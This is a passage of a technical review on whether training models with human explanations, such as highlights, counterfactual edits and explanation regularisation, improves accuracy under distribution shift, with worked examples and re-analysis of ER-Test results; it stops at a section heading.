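# Do Human Explanations Help Models Generalise to Unfamiliar Data?

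## What are human explanations in training, and what counts as unfamiliar data?

Machine-learning models usually learn a task from examples that each pair an input with its correct answer. A human explanation, which many papers call a rationale, is any information from a person about why that answer is right. Researchers train models on these explanations partly because they hope a model that has learned why an answer is right will keep answering correctly when the data changes.

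A model trained on answers alone can learn to rely on the wrong evidence. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) trained a classifier to sort IMDb film reviews into positive and negative, and it was right on 95.9% of the test reviews. One of these reviews praised a film's "outstanding acting abilities" and ended with the score 7/10. The classifier labelled it positive. When an editing program changed the score to 4/10 and left the praise in place, the classifier labelled the review negative. Across 902 reviews where a very small edit flipped the prediction, scores were among the items the program replaced far more often than their frequency would suggest. Ross and colleagues concluded that the classifier may ignore the content of a review whenever the review contains a score.

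The score is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Thumbs up?* explains that film reviews suited early research because reviewers often attach a rating, which a program can convert into a label without anyone labelling by hand. Scores are therefore common in this kind of data, but a tweet about the same film usually has none. A person who had to justify the label "positive" would probably mark the phrase about the acting and the remark that the writer was "impressed by the depth" of the characters. Those marks are a highlight, the simplest form of human explanation.

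### Training on answers, and the two usual tasks

In ordinary supervised training, a loss function L measures how far the model's output f(x) lies from the correct label y. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss over the n training examples small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The loss does not depend on how the model arrives at its output. A classifier that uses only the score and one that uses the whole review have the same loss wherever both are right, so training does little to favour the second.

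Most studies of human explanations use two tasks, sentiment classification and natural language inference. In sentiment classification, the model sorts texts by the opinion they express. In natural language inference, it receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The tasks complement each other because opinions matter more than stated facts in sentiment classification, and less in inference. The standard training sets for inference are SNLI and MNLI, which draws on several genres of text. These sets also contain shortcuts. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained a model on SNLI's hypotheses alone.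 It still labelled 69% of the test pairs correctly, where always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

### The forms an explanation can take

In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) found 65 datasets of textual explanations. They say a highlight, meaning the input words marked as evidence for a label, should be compact and sufficient to justify the label. Datasets differ on whether it should also cover all the evidence. For example, one review calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer won't "waste any more words on it". The first phrase alone justifies the label "negative", but the second is also evidence. This matters when training uses the highlights. For instance, if a model is penalised for relying on unmarked words, an incomplete highlight would mean it is also penalised for using good evidence.

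Highlighting every example takes a lot of work, and using one word list for the whole task takes less. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) used two existing dictionaries of sentiment words, AFINN and SenticNet, to mark words automatically in each training review. If such a list contains "awful", the word is marked even in "I thought it would be awful, but it wasn't". For images, people mark a region instead of highlighting words. In a photograph of a seagull on a beach, a person outlines the bird and leaves out the sand because, in the words of Kaushik and colleagues, "the beach is not what makes a seagull a seagull".

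A written reason can bring in knowledge that the input does not contain. One inference example has a race dog running on a track as its premise and the same dog running around his yard as its hypothesis. The label is contradiction, and the annotator's reason reads: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." No choice of highlighted words could convey that. (Some datasets constrain the form of the reason, for example to a chain of facts; Wiegreffe and Marasović class these separately as structured explanations.)

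People can also explain by editing. A counterfactual edit is a minimal change to an input that changes its correct label. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest" and raised the score from 3 stars to 8. The edited review is a new training example with its own label, so using it requires no change to the training procedure. But to a person, the score is part of what makes the review negative, so an explanation does not automatically steer a model away from the shortcut in the opening example.

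Stated principles are the most general form of explanation. A person writes down a rule of conduct and the reason for it, rather than justifying a single answer. One such rule is that an assistant should point out a serious risk the user has overlooked, because people cannot weigh a danger they do not know about. These rules cover situations for which nobody has written an example.

### Kinds of distribution shift

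Data is unfamiliar, in the technical sense, when it comes from a different process than the training data. This difference is called a distribution shift. Tests on such data are out-of-distribution, while tests on data from the same process as the training data are in-distribution. The process can be split into P(x), which describes what inputs occur, and P(y|x), which describes how labels depend on inputs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses this split to define two main kinds of shift.

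In a covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose the film-review classifier is used on reviews of kitchen appliances. The vocabulary is different, but a review is still positive if its writer liked the item. A change of topic, source or genre like this one is also called "out-of-domain".

In a concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes. Suppose the site that runs the classifier decides to label lukewarm film reviews positive instead of negative. The same text now has a different correct answer, and highlights that annotators made under the old rule support the wrong one. Tamang and colleagues also count classes missing from the training data as concept shift, such as when a model trained only on cats and dogs is shown a fox.

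In subpopulation shift, the groups that make up the training data appear later in different proportions. Suppose the classifier is right on 98% of reviews that include a score and 70% of those that don't (invented figures). If nine reviews in ten include a score, its overall accuracy is about 95%. If only one in ten does, accuracy falls to about 73%, even though its accuracy on each kind of review hasn't changed. When the group is visible in the input, as it is here, subpopulation shift is a special case of covariate shift. It is still useful to treat the two separately, because in subpopulation shift the model had a chance to learn every group in training.

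A shortcut can fail even when the labelling rule stays the same. Kaushik and colleagues found that simple linear classifiers treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. On a site for horror fans, many favourable reviews will contain "horror". A reader who sees the full text labels it by the same rule as before, so P(y|x) has not changed. But the relation between that one word and the label has changed, so a model that relied on the word now makes mistakes. Most experiments on human explanations concern failures of this sort, since they keep the task and change the data.

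### Testing on unfamiliar data

The simplest test is an unseen dataset for the same task. Joshi and colleagues trained on short film reviews and tested, with no further training, on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and longer film reviews. This kind of test is the closest to how people use models in practice, but datasets differ in many ways at once, such as topic, length and labelling habits, so we can't tell which difference caused a drop or a gain. The shift may also be mild. Their model without explanations scored 94.2% on the original reviews and still reached 90.7% on Amazon and 92.1% on Yelp, which left little room for explanations to help. The gap was far wider in natural language inference, where the same kind of model fell from 76.2 on SNLI to 46.2 on MNLI in macro F1, a score that weights the classes equally.

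Contrast sets instead test a model on examples close to the original data. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, observe that datasets have systematic gaps. For example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in SNLI's entailment pairs, in either the training set or the test set, so an ordinary test cannot expose a model that exploits their absence. They propose that experts make small changes to test items, usually so that the correct label changes. The consistency score is the percentage of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original.

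On IMDb reviews, BERT, a widely used language model of the time, scored 93.8% on the originals, 84.2% on the edited versions and 77.8% on consistency. People scored about 94% on both versions, so the edited reviews were not simply harder. BERT's error rates on the originals (6.2%) and the edits (15.8%) add up to 22.0%, and it got at least one version wrong in 22.2% of pairs, so it can hardly ever have got both wrong. Since the two versions have opposite labels, its typical failure must have been to give both the same answer, as a model would if it overlooked the changed words.

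Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, because they can reveal that a model's decision boundary is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right. Consistency also gets harder to achieve as the sets grow, which makes comparisons between datasets unreliable. A model trained on counterfactual edits has already seen examples much like those in a contrast set, so the test is no longer clearly out-of-distribution for that model.

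A challenge set tests whether models rely on a particular suspected shortcut. The best known is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built for natural language inference in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models assume entailment when all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and when it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. The MNLI training set encourages this, with 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In HANS, the suspected rules give the right answer for half of the 30,000 sentence pairs, which were generated from templates. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", though both contain the same words.

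The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested did well on MNLI. On HANS, where chance is 50%, they were nearly perfect where the rules work and mostly below 10% where the rules fail. These results are strong evidence of a particular mistake, but we can infer little from them about accuracy on natural text. The two halves of HANS also need separate scores, because a model that becomes more likely to answer "not entailed" for any reason will do better where the rules fail and worse where they work.

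Functional tests extend the template method to a whole list of abilities. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool that fills slots in a sentence to produce many cases, such as "I didn't love the food". Some of its tests have fixed correct answers. Others check how the prediction responds to a change in the input. Replacing one city with another should not change the predicted sentiment, and adding "You are lame" should not make it more positive. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts these perturbations to large language models.

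The results can reveal differences between models that score similarly on an ordinary test. BERT and a successor, RoBERTa, scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard set of film-review sentences. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. But the sentences are artificial, and a failure can come from the test's conventions. Both models failed more than 80% of cases like "The company is Australian", where the expected answer was "neutral". Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral when the model's probability for "positive" fell between one third and two thirds, which is a demanding standard for models trained only on positive and negative examples.

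### Baselines and seeds

To credit explanations with a gain on any of these tests, researchers need a label-only baseline, which is the same model trained on the same examples without the explanations. Counterfactual edits also add examples, so their baseline needs an equal number of extra ordinary examples. In the experiments of Kaushik and colleagues, BERT scored 87.4% on ordinary film reviews after training on 1,700 of them, 88.5% after training on those plus 1,700 edited ones, and 90.2% after training on 3,400 ordinary reviews. Compared with the baseline of equal size, the edits lowered accuracy on familiar data.

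Chance could also explain a difference between two models. Training involves random choices, such as some of the starting parameters and the order of the examples, which are set by a number called the seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, varying only these two things. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on in-distribution data. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A researcher who trained one model with explanations and one without could therefore find a large benefit or harm even if the explanations had no effect. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) criticises papers for reporting improvements on such test sets without examining whether the results were stable.

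Averaging over a few seeds can still leave a lot of noise. The label-only model of Joshi and colleagues averaged 89.8% on the longer film reviews over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If a model trained with explanations varied as much, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a gain of five points could easily be luck. Keeping only the runs that score best on validation data doesn't solve the problem either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task, in which the top 15% on validation data beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points.

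## Why might an explanation help on unfamiliar data, and what must be true for it to do so?

Many rules usually fit the same set of labelled examples. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, describe models that learned to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays partly by exploiting hospital tags on the images, and that generalised poorly as a result. A rule based on the tag and a rule based on the lungs can both match the training labels, so the labels do not determine which one the model learns. Heo and colleagues call such data under-specified, following D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A radiologist who marks the tag as irrelevant supplies information that the labels lack.

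The 100 BERT models that scored almost alike on MNLI but very differently on HANS had likewise all seen the same labels.

If two rules fit the labels equally well, a model can use an explanation to choose between them without losing accuracy on familiar data. But often one rule fits the labels better, and that rule can be the wrong one for new data. The model then has to give up some accuracy on familiar data to do better on new data.

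### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose half of a set of film reviews are positive, and a classifier receives two features of each review, tone and genre. The tone of the opinion words matches the label 85% of the time on every site. The genre ("romantic" suggesting positive, "horror" negative) matches the label 95% of the time in the training data, but only 50% of the time on a new site, no better than chance. Tone and genre are independent given the label, so among positive reviews, for example, knowing the genre doesn't help predict the tone.

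The best rule for the training data weighs each feature by its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is how often the feature agrees with the label:

$$\text{tone: } \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx 1.73 \qquad\qquad \text{genre: } \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 2.94$$

The rule gives genre more weight than tone, so it always follows the genre when the two conflict. It scores 95% on the training data and 50% on the new site. More training reviews of the same kind would not help, because following the genre is the best policy on the training data. Tone and genre conflict in 18.5% of the training reviews, and genre is right in 77% of those.

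Now suppose annotators highlight the opinion words, and training penalises the model for using anything else, a method called explanation regularisation. The penalty applies to the model's attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input influenced the output. If the penalty is strong enough, the model can use only the tone, and it scores 85% on both sites. That is 10 points lower than before on familiar data and 35 points higher on the new site.

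Small changes to the set-up change this result a great deal:

| Case | Labels only: training data | Labels only: new data | With penalty: training data | With penalty: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut is unmarked and falls to 50% | 95% | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Shortcut is unmarked and falls only to 90% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Marked feature falls from 85% to 50%, unmarked one stays at 95% | 95% | 95% | 85% | 50% |
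| Shortcut lies inside the marked region | 95% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Three independent stable features are marked, shortcut falls to 50% | 97.8% | 80.5% | 93.9% | 93.9% |

If the genre still agreed with the label 90% of the time on the new site, the penalty would lower accuracy there by five points. A shortcut has to lose most of its advantage before dropping it improves accuracy. In this example, the genre would have to agree with the label less than 85% of the time.

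The third case reverses the roles, and the penalty does serious harm. Annotators of thriller reviews might reasonably highlight "unpredictable" as praise, but it is not praise in a review of an oven. A model limited to such words loses other evidence that would still have worked on the new data.

In the fourth case, the penalty has no effect. When an annotator highlights the whole phrase "a dull horror film", the highlight covers the genre as well as the opinion, so the penalty does not stop the model from using "horror".

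The last case is probably closer to real text, which tends to contain several signs of the writer's opinion. When all three stable features agree, they outweigh the genre even in a model trained on labels alone. That model therefore does better on the new site, and the gain from the penalty shrinks from 35 points to about 13.

### Do people mark evidence that keeps its value?

The usual reason to expect explanations to help on unfamiliar data is that people tend to explain an answer by what causes it, and a causal mechanism should keep working in a new setting where a mere correlation might not. The theory behind this rests on the strict assumptions that the features include all the direct causes of the answer and that the mechanism stays the same while other things change. Even then, a model that uses the causes is guaranteed only to have the smallest worst-case error when the features may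 change by any amount, and other models can do much better after a mild change.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 tasks that use tables of data about people. For each task, they used published research to choose the features that most clearly influence the outcome, such as education and past smoking among the 4 of 25 features chosen for diabetes. They trained some models on only the chosen features and others on all the available features, then tested them on familiar and new groups of people. In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features were more accurate on both kinds of group. Models that also used features that might be causes did better than those with only the chosen features, but still worse than those with all of them.

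Choosing features in this way is like giving one explanation for the whole task and deleting every feature it leaves out. These results are therefore a reason not to penalise a model for every use of unmarked evidence.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the tests did not meet the theory's assumptions. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many of the features chosen as causes were the ones whose relation to the outcome changed most between groups. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. For many of the other features, the relation hardly changed. In a simulation with one causal feature and several non-causal ones, the model with all the features did better when the non-causal relations stayed the same, and the causal model did better when those relations reversed.

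Machlanski and colleagues defend the theory, but their reply offers little support for applying it in practice. Nastl and Hardt chose their features carefully and, on Machlanski and colleagues' reading, still often chose ones that shifted. Annotators who spend a few seconds on each example may well do no better, though highlighting a word is different enough from choosing a column in a table that we can't be sure.

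Whether a method appears to help also depends on the test. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular tests of generalisation do not contain the harmful changes in shortcuts that they are supposed to measure. On such a test, a method that removes shortcuts has little to gain, like the penalty in the example when the genre still agrees 90% of the time. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging results over varied test examples can also make shortcuts look harmless.

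### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general bound that makes these trade-offs more precise. It concerns a model h that learns from a source domain S and then meets a target domain T. Without a term that accounts for finite samples, it is:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

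Here ε_S and ε_T are the model's error rates in the source and target domains, and H is the set of models that training can choose from. The divergence d measures how much the inputs differ between the domains, based on how often models in H disagree with each other. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between a pair's disagreement rates in the two domains. λ is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single model in H achieves.

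An explanation that rules out some models makes H smaller, and this can affect all three terms. The source error may rise, as it did in the film example. The divergence can only fall or stay the same, because there are fewer pairs of models to compare, but λ can only rise or stay the same, because there are fewer candidates for the best model.

In the film example, let H contain every rule that uses tone and genre. The tone rule and the genre rule disagree on 18.5% of the training reviews and 50% of the new ones, so half the divergence is 0.315. The best rule for both sites follows tone, with an error of 0.15 on each, so λ is 0.30. The bound for the label-only model is then 0.05 + 0.315 + 0.30 = 0.665. With the penalty, only rules based on tone remain, so the divergence is zero and the bound is 0.15 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.45. The true errors are 0.50 without the penalty and 0.15 with it. The bound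 is very loose (an error of 0.665 is worse than guessing), but it falls with the penalty, as the true error does.

The bound also reflects the harm done when people mark the feature that stops being useful on unfamiliar data. Removing the reliable feature reduces the divergence to zero but raises λ from 0.10 to 0.65, and the bound rises from 0.465 to 0.80.

Researchers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart, but they need labels from the new domain to estimate λ. Without those labels, they can detect that the inputs have changed but cannot check whether the annotators marked the right evidence.

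### Explanations as limits on the set of models

Earlier experiments had suggested that explanations can improve both accuracy and robustness to changes in test conditions. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) wanted a theory of why, and in *Learning with Explanation Constraints* they worked out how explanations shrink H and how much this helps.

In their framework, a person specifies which values a model's attributions may take on a given input, for example "near zero on the background". A loss φ measures how badly a model violates these limits, and training considers only models whose average φ is at most some tolerance τ. If n is the number of labelled examples and explained inputs are unlimited, the model with the fewest training errors in this smaller set satisfies, with probability at least 1−δ:

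$$\mathrm{err}(h) \le \mathrm{err}(h^*_\tau) + 2R_n(\mathcal{H}_{\phi,\tau}) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first term is the error of the best model that respects the limits. The second contains the Rademacher complexity R_n, which measures how well the allowed models could fit random labels on n examples. If the allowed models can fit almost anything, finding a good one takes many labelled examples, so limits that reduce R_n reduce the number needed. But the limits may also exclude the good models, which would raise the first term.

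In theory, an explanation can greatly reduce the number of labelled examples a model needs. For linear models on evenly spread, high-dimensional data, Pukdee and colleagues consider an explanation that fixes the direction of the model's weights to within an angle τ. This multiplies the usual complexity bound by roughly sin τ, which is about a tenth when τ is 0.1 radians (about six degrees). Because the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labelled examples, a hundredth of the examples would then give the same complexity bound. But few human explanations are so informative. For a linear model, the exact gradient at a single input gives all the weights, whereas a highlight only indicates roughly which words matter.

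The theorem from Pukdee and colleagues covers error only on the distribution that the labelled examples and explained inputs are drawn from. It can explain why explanations reduce the need for labelled data, but it guarantees nothing when the distribution shifts, so something else must account for the robustness in earlier experiments.

They also point out that the benefit disappears as labelled data grows, because the complexity of both the full set and the restricted set goes to zero. If the best model for the training distribution violates the limits, imposing them hurts performance instead. In the film example, the penalty lowers performance on familiar data by 10 points.

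On the new site, the gain remains as training data grows, because genre is still the better guide in the extra training reviews. Increasing the training set can therefore help tell the two benefits apart. If explanations mainly save labelled data, their advantage should shrink on both familiar and new data, whereas if they remove a shortcut, the advantage on new data should persist.

All of this assumes that a model that satisfies the constraints at the training inputs also satisfies them elsewhere. Heo and colleagues built a simple counterexample. They trained a small neural network on points with two coordinates and penalised any sensitivity to the second one. The network's decision boundary was almost perfectly vertical at every training point but curved overall, so the second coordinate still affected predictions. They could straighten the boundary by forcing the whole function to be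 very smooth, but that much smoothing can reduce accuracy.

Their alternative is to alter the irrelevant parts of each training input and require the same answer. This also has limits when there are many irrelevant features. In a linear example, they give the model one relevant but noisy feature and D irrelevant features that match the answer exactly. They add random noise to the irrelevant features during training. The relevant feature receives a weight of K/(K+D), where K is larger when that feature is less noisy. With K = 10, its weight is one half if there are 10 irrelevant features and one tenth if there are 90. They got their best results by combining this method with the penalty.

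### Explanations as inputs, targets or priors

Limiting attributions is only one way to use an explanation. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) sorts the methods by the role the explanation plays in training. The explanation can be a target, which the model learns to produce along with the answer; an input, which the model reads as extra text before answering; or a prior, which makes some models more likely than others before the labels are taken into account. Penalties on attributions use the explanation as a prior.

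Hase and Bansal argue that these roles can have the same effect. In a simple regression, for example, a teacher could steer a student to any desired estimate either by adding one well-chosen data point or by changing the student's prior. In practice, the roles have different problems. A written explanation often gives away the answer, so a model given the explanation for its own test example is partly given the label. To avoid this, Hase and Bansal had their model search the training set for explanations of other examples and use those instead.

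They tested this on an artificial task with sequences of 20 integers. The label depended on whether one integer appeared more often than another, for example whether there were more 80s than 40s. The first two integers, an index and an indicator, determined which pair to compare. There were 500 index values with 10 training sequences each, and the explanation for each sequence listed its index and the two candidate pairs.

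Explanations help when they contain something the model cannot easily infer. RoBERTa reached about 62% without explanations and over 98% when it could retrieve them. Training it on ten times as many sequences without explanations raised the 62% to 87%. But when there were only a few index values, and therefore many examples of each, the model learned without explanations which integers to count.

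One experiment resembles the film example. Hase and Bansal made the irrelevant pair of integers always agree with the relevant pair in training, but only half the time in testing. Retrieved explanations did not help the model choose the right pair, and accuracy stayed around 75%, which a model can reach by answering "yes" whenever either pair suggests it. Even explanations that named only the relevant pair failed, whether or not the two pairs agreed in training. A person would read those two integers as an instruction to count them, but the model received them as two more integers at the end of a sequence, and nothing in its training had established what they meant.

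This seems to me the paper's most important result for distribution shift, because the explanations failed where people most expect them to work.

A penalty avoids this problem because the researcher decides in advance what a mark means. Text has no such rule, so the model has to know how to interpret it. Hase and Bansal expected models to learn this in pretraining, the earlier training on large amounts of text. Today's language models follow written instructions far better than RoBERTa did. Hase and Bansal also saw an opposing trend, in which an explanation can add less when the model already knows more.

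Retrieval produced no statistically significant gain on three real datasets, one of them SNLI with written reasons, with differences ranging from −0.35 to +0.63 points. By comparison, doubling the labelled examples from 5,000 to 10,000 on one of these datasets raised the label-only baseline's accuracy by 1.28 points. These tests were in-distribution, so they do not rule out a benefit on unfamiliar data.

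### Conditions for a benefit

Six things must be true for an explanation to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data by steering a model away from a shortcut. Experiments can check each of them.

1. On the new data, the shortcut is a worse guide than the evidence people marked. The label-only baseline should then lose accuracy there, mostly on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong answer.
2. The marked evidence keeps its value. A model that sees only the marked parts should do about as well on new data as on familiar data.
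3. The marks leave the shortcut out. When researchers know the shortcut, they can count how often it falls inside a highlight or a marked region.
4. Training changes what the model uses on new inputs as well as on the training inputs. If it does, altering the unmarked parts of a new input should rarely change the prediction.
5. The explanation adds something that the model could not get from pretraining or from more labels. The gain on new data should survive a comparison with a label-only baseline that has extra labelled examples worth the same annotation effort.
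6. The gain comes from the content of the explanation. It should disappear when researchers swap explanations between examples or replace them with random marks, since a penalty can also help simply by restraining the model.

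## Does matching a model's attention to human highlights improve accuracy on new datasets?

The first experiments with highlights aimed to save annotation work. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, pointed out that a label doesn't identify which words in a review were responsible for it. One of them highlighted phrases in 1,800 IMDb film reviews that recommended seeing or avoiding the film, about 8.5 per review.

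Their classifier gave every word a weight and added up the weights of the words in a review. For each highlight, they made a copy of the review without that phrase and required the classifier to be less sure of the label. If x represents the words of a positive review, v the words of the copy and w the weights, the requirement is:

$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu$$

Here μ sets how much less sure the classifier must be, and training penalises violations of this requirement but allows them. Since x and v differ only in the highlighted words, the classifier meets the requirement by giving those words enough total weight. The requirement doesn't limit the weight on other words, so a classifier could satisfy it and still use the film's genre.

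With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, or to 91.7% when only half of the reviews were highlighted. The 200 test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so these gains don't show whether highlights help on unfamiliar data. A method in *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) that treats highlights as noisy evidence of the annotator's own weights did better still.

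### How explanation regularisation works

A neural network has no single weight for each word, so explanation regularisation starts by computing attributions. A transformer, the type of network behind BERT and its successors, builds its representation of a text in layers, and attention weights in each layer determine how much each word contributes. Top-layer attention, one of two common ways to compute attributions, uses the weights in the last layer. This takes little computation but ignores the earlier layers.

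The other way is input times gradient. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and each number's gradient measures how much the output for a label would change if that number changed slightly. Multiplying each number by its gradient and adding up the products gives the word's score. This method takes the whole network into account.

The next step is to compare the attributions with the highlight. Let a_t be the attribution of word t, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let h_t be 1 if a person marked the word and 0 otherwise. The mean absolute error over the n words is then the explanation loss:

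$$L_{\text{expl}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |a_t - h_t|$$

Training minimises this together with the ordinary task loss, and λ sets how much the explanation counts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{expl}}$$

In an invented example, an annotator marks only "dull" in the review "a dull horror film". Model A relies mostly on "horror" and gives the correct label, negative, a probability of 0.90. Model B relies mostly on "dull" and gives it 0.85. The task loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability.

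| | a | dull | horror | film | Explanation loss | Task loss | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | | | |
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.105 | 0.505 | 0.145 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.163 | 0.288 | 0.175 |

For Model A, the four differences are 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.4. When λ is 1, Model B has the lower total loss, so training moves towards it even though it is less confident in the right answer. When λ is 0.1, Model A has the lower total loss because the highlight has too little weight to change the result. At test time, the model receives only the text.

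How the scores are scaled can change which raw scores minimise the penalty. Joshi and colleagues multiply the raw input-times-gradient scores by 100 and pass them through a sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A raw score of zero becomes 0.5, so an unmarked word with no influence still incurs a penalty. Its scaled score gets close to 0 only if the word counts against the label.

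### The largest set of tests

ER-Test, by Joshi and colleagues, is the main source for the claim that explanation regularisation helps on new datasets. They trained BigBird-Base, a BERT-era model that can read long texts, on either short film reviews or e-SNLI, which is SNLI with human highlights. They combined three ways of computing attributions with six ways of comparing them to highlights, and trained each of the 18 resulting variants with three seeds and λ set to 1.

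A rule produced the film highlights from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases, so nobody had marked them as reasons for a label. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reports that 46% of the words are highlighted in a version of the dataset built this way, so the penalty leaves a model with many words to use.

The table shows the label-only baseline and four of the variants. "Order" is a looser comparison that only requires marked words to score higher than unmarked ones. The learned extractor is a model trained to produce attributions, and cross-entropy is another way to compare attributions with the highlight. The first four score columns give accuracy and the last two give macro F1.

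| Training | Short film reviews (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | SNLI (familiar) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.22 | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 | 76.18 | 46.15 |
| Input times gradient, mean absolute error | 94.11 | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 | 78.77 | 52.41 |
| Input times gradient, order | 94.37 | 89.47 | 87.95 | 84.50 | 79.11 | 55.26 |
| Top-layer attention, mean absolute error | 93.89 | 92.18 | 94.75 | 96.17 | 76.94 | 50.26 |
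| Learned extractor, cross-entropy | 94.05 | 86.37 | 83.55 | 74.67 | 69.05 | 40.94 |

With input times gradient and mean absolute error, accuracy rose by 1.3 points on product reviews, 2.5 on restaurant reviews and 5.7 on long film reviews. Accuracy on familiar reviews hardly changed. The order variant had the best MNLI score, 9.1 points above the baseline, but lowered accuracy on all three unfamiliar review datasets.

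Accuracy on familiar data is little help in choosing between variants. All 18 scored between 93.8% and 94.9% on the short film reviews, but between 74.7% and 96.7% on the long ones. A developer with no labelled data from the new setting could therefore easily choose a harmful variant.

The other tests also gave mixed results. The variant with input times gradient and mean absolute error raised consistency from 73.9% to 81.5% on IMDb contrast sets, but only from 16.8% to 17.5% on contrast sets for inference. The same variant reduced the failure rate from 59.7% to 37.5% on template sentences where an edit turns a negative statement positive. When a template negated the premise of an inference pair, the baseline failed 99.9% of the time and the input-times-gradient variants failed at least 91% of the time.

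### Would the gains survive more training runs?

Joshi and colleagues call the gains from input times gradient with mean absolute error statistically significant, based on a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages while allowing for different spreads. But applying that test to their published averages and standard deviations gives p-values between about 0.12 and 0.15 for the three review datasets, well above their threshold of 0.05. The best MNLI result has a p-value of about 0.03, but it is the best of 18 variants, so some of the gain is probably luck.

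The main source of uncertainty is the baseline, whose scores on the long film reviews varied widely between seeds. Three runs scoring roughly 94%, 94% and 82% would produce the same average and spread, so one low-scoring baseline run could account for most of the gain.

All six variants that used top-layer attention beat the baseline on all four unfamiliar datasets. These 24 wins support the method, but less strongly than 24 independent comparisons would, because the 18 comparisons on reviews all use the same three baseline runs. If those runs were unlucky, every variant would look good on reviews.

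*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024), which used 15 seeds, suggests that the earlier gains were overestimates. A BigBird model trained on the same short film reviews had an average macro F1 of 91.0 on the long ones when it learned from labels only, 93.1 when its top-layer attention was also matched to human highlights, and 91.1 when input times gradient was matched instead. The gain from attention was 2.1 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, down from 6.3 points in the earlier study, and the gain from input times gradient was 0.1 points, down from 5.7. On Yelp, where the labels-only model already scored 94.4, matching attention added 0.7 points.

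Ferreira and colleagues also noticed that explanation regularisation led to fewer very poor runs. With attention, the standard deviation on the long reviews fell from 4.4 to 2.4. This may be the most useful effect for film reviews, because a developer who trains a single model could otherwise get one of the bad ones. (They doubt that a greater reliance on the marked words causes the improvement.)

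### Natural language inference with stronger baselines

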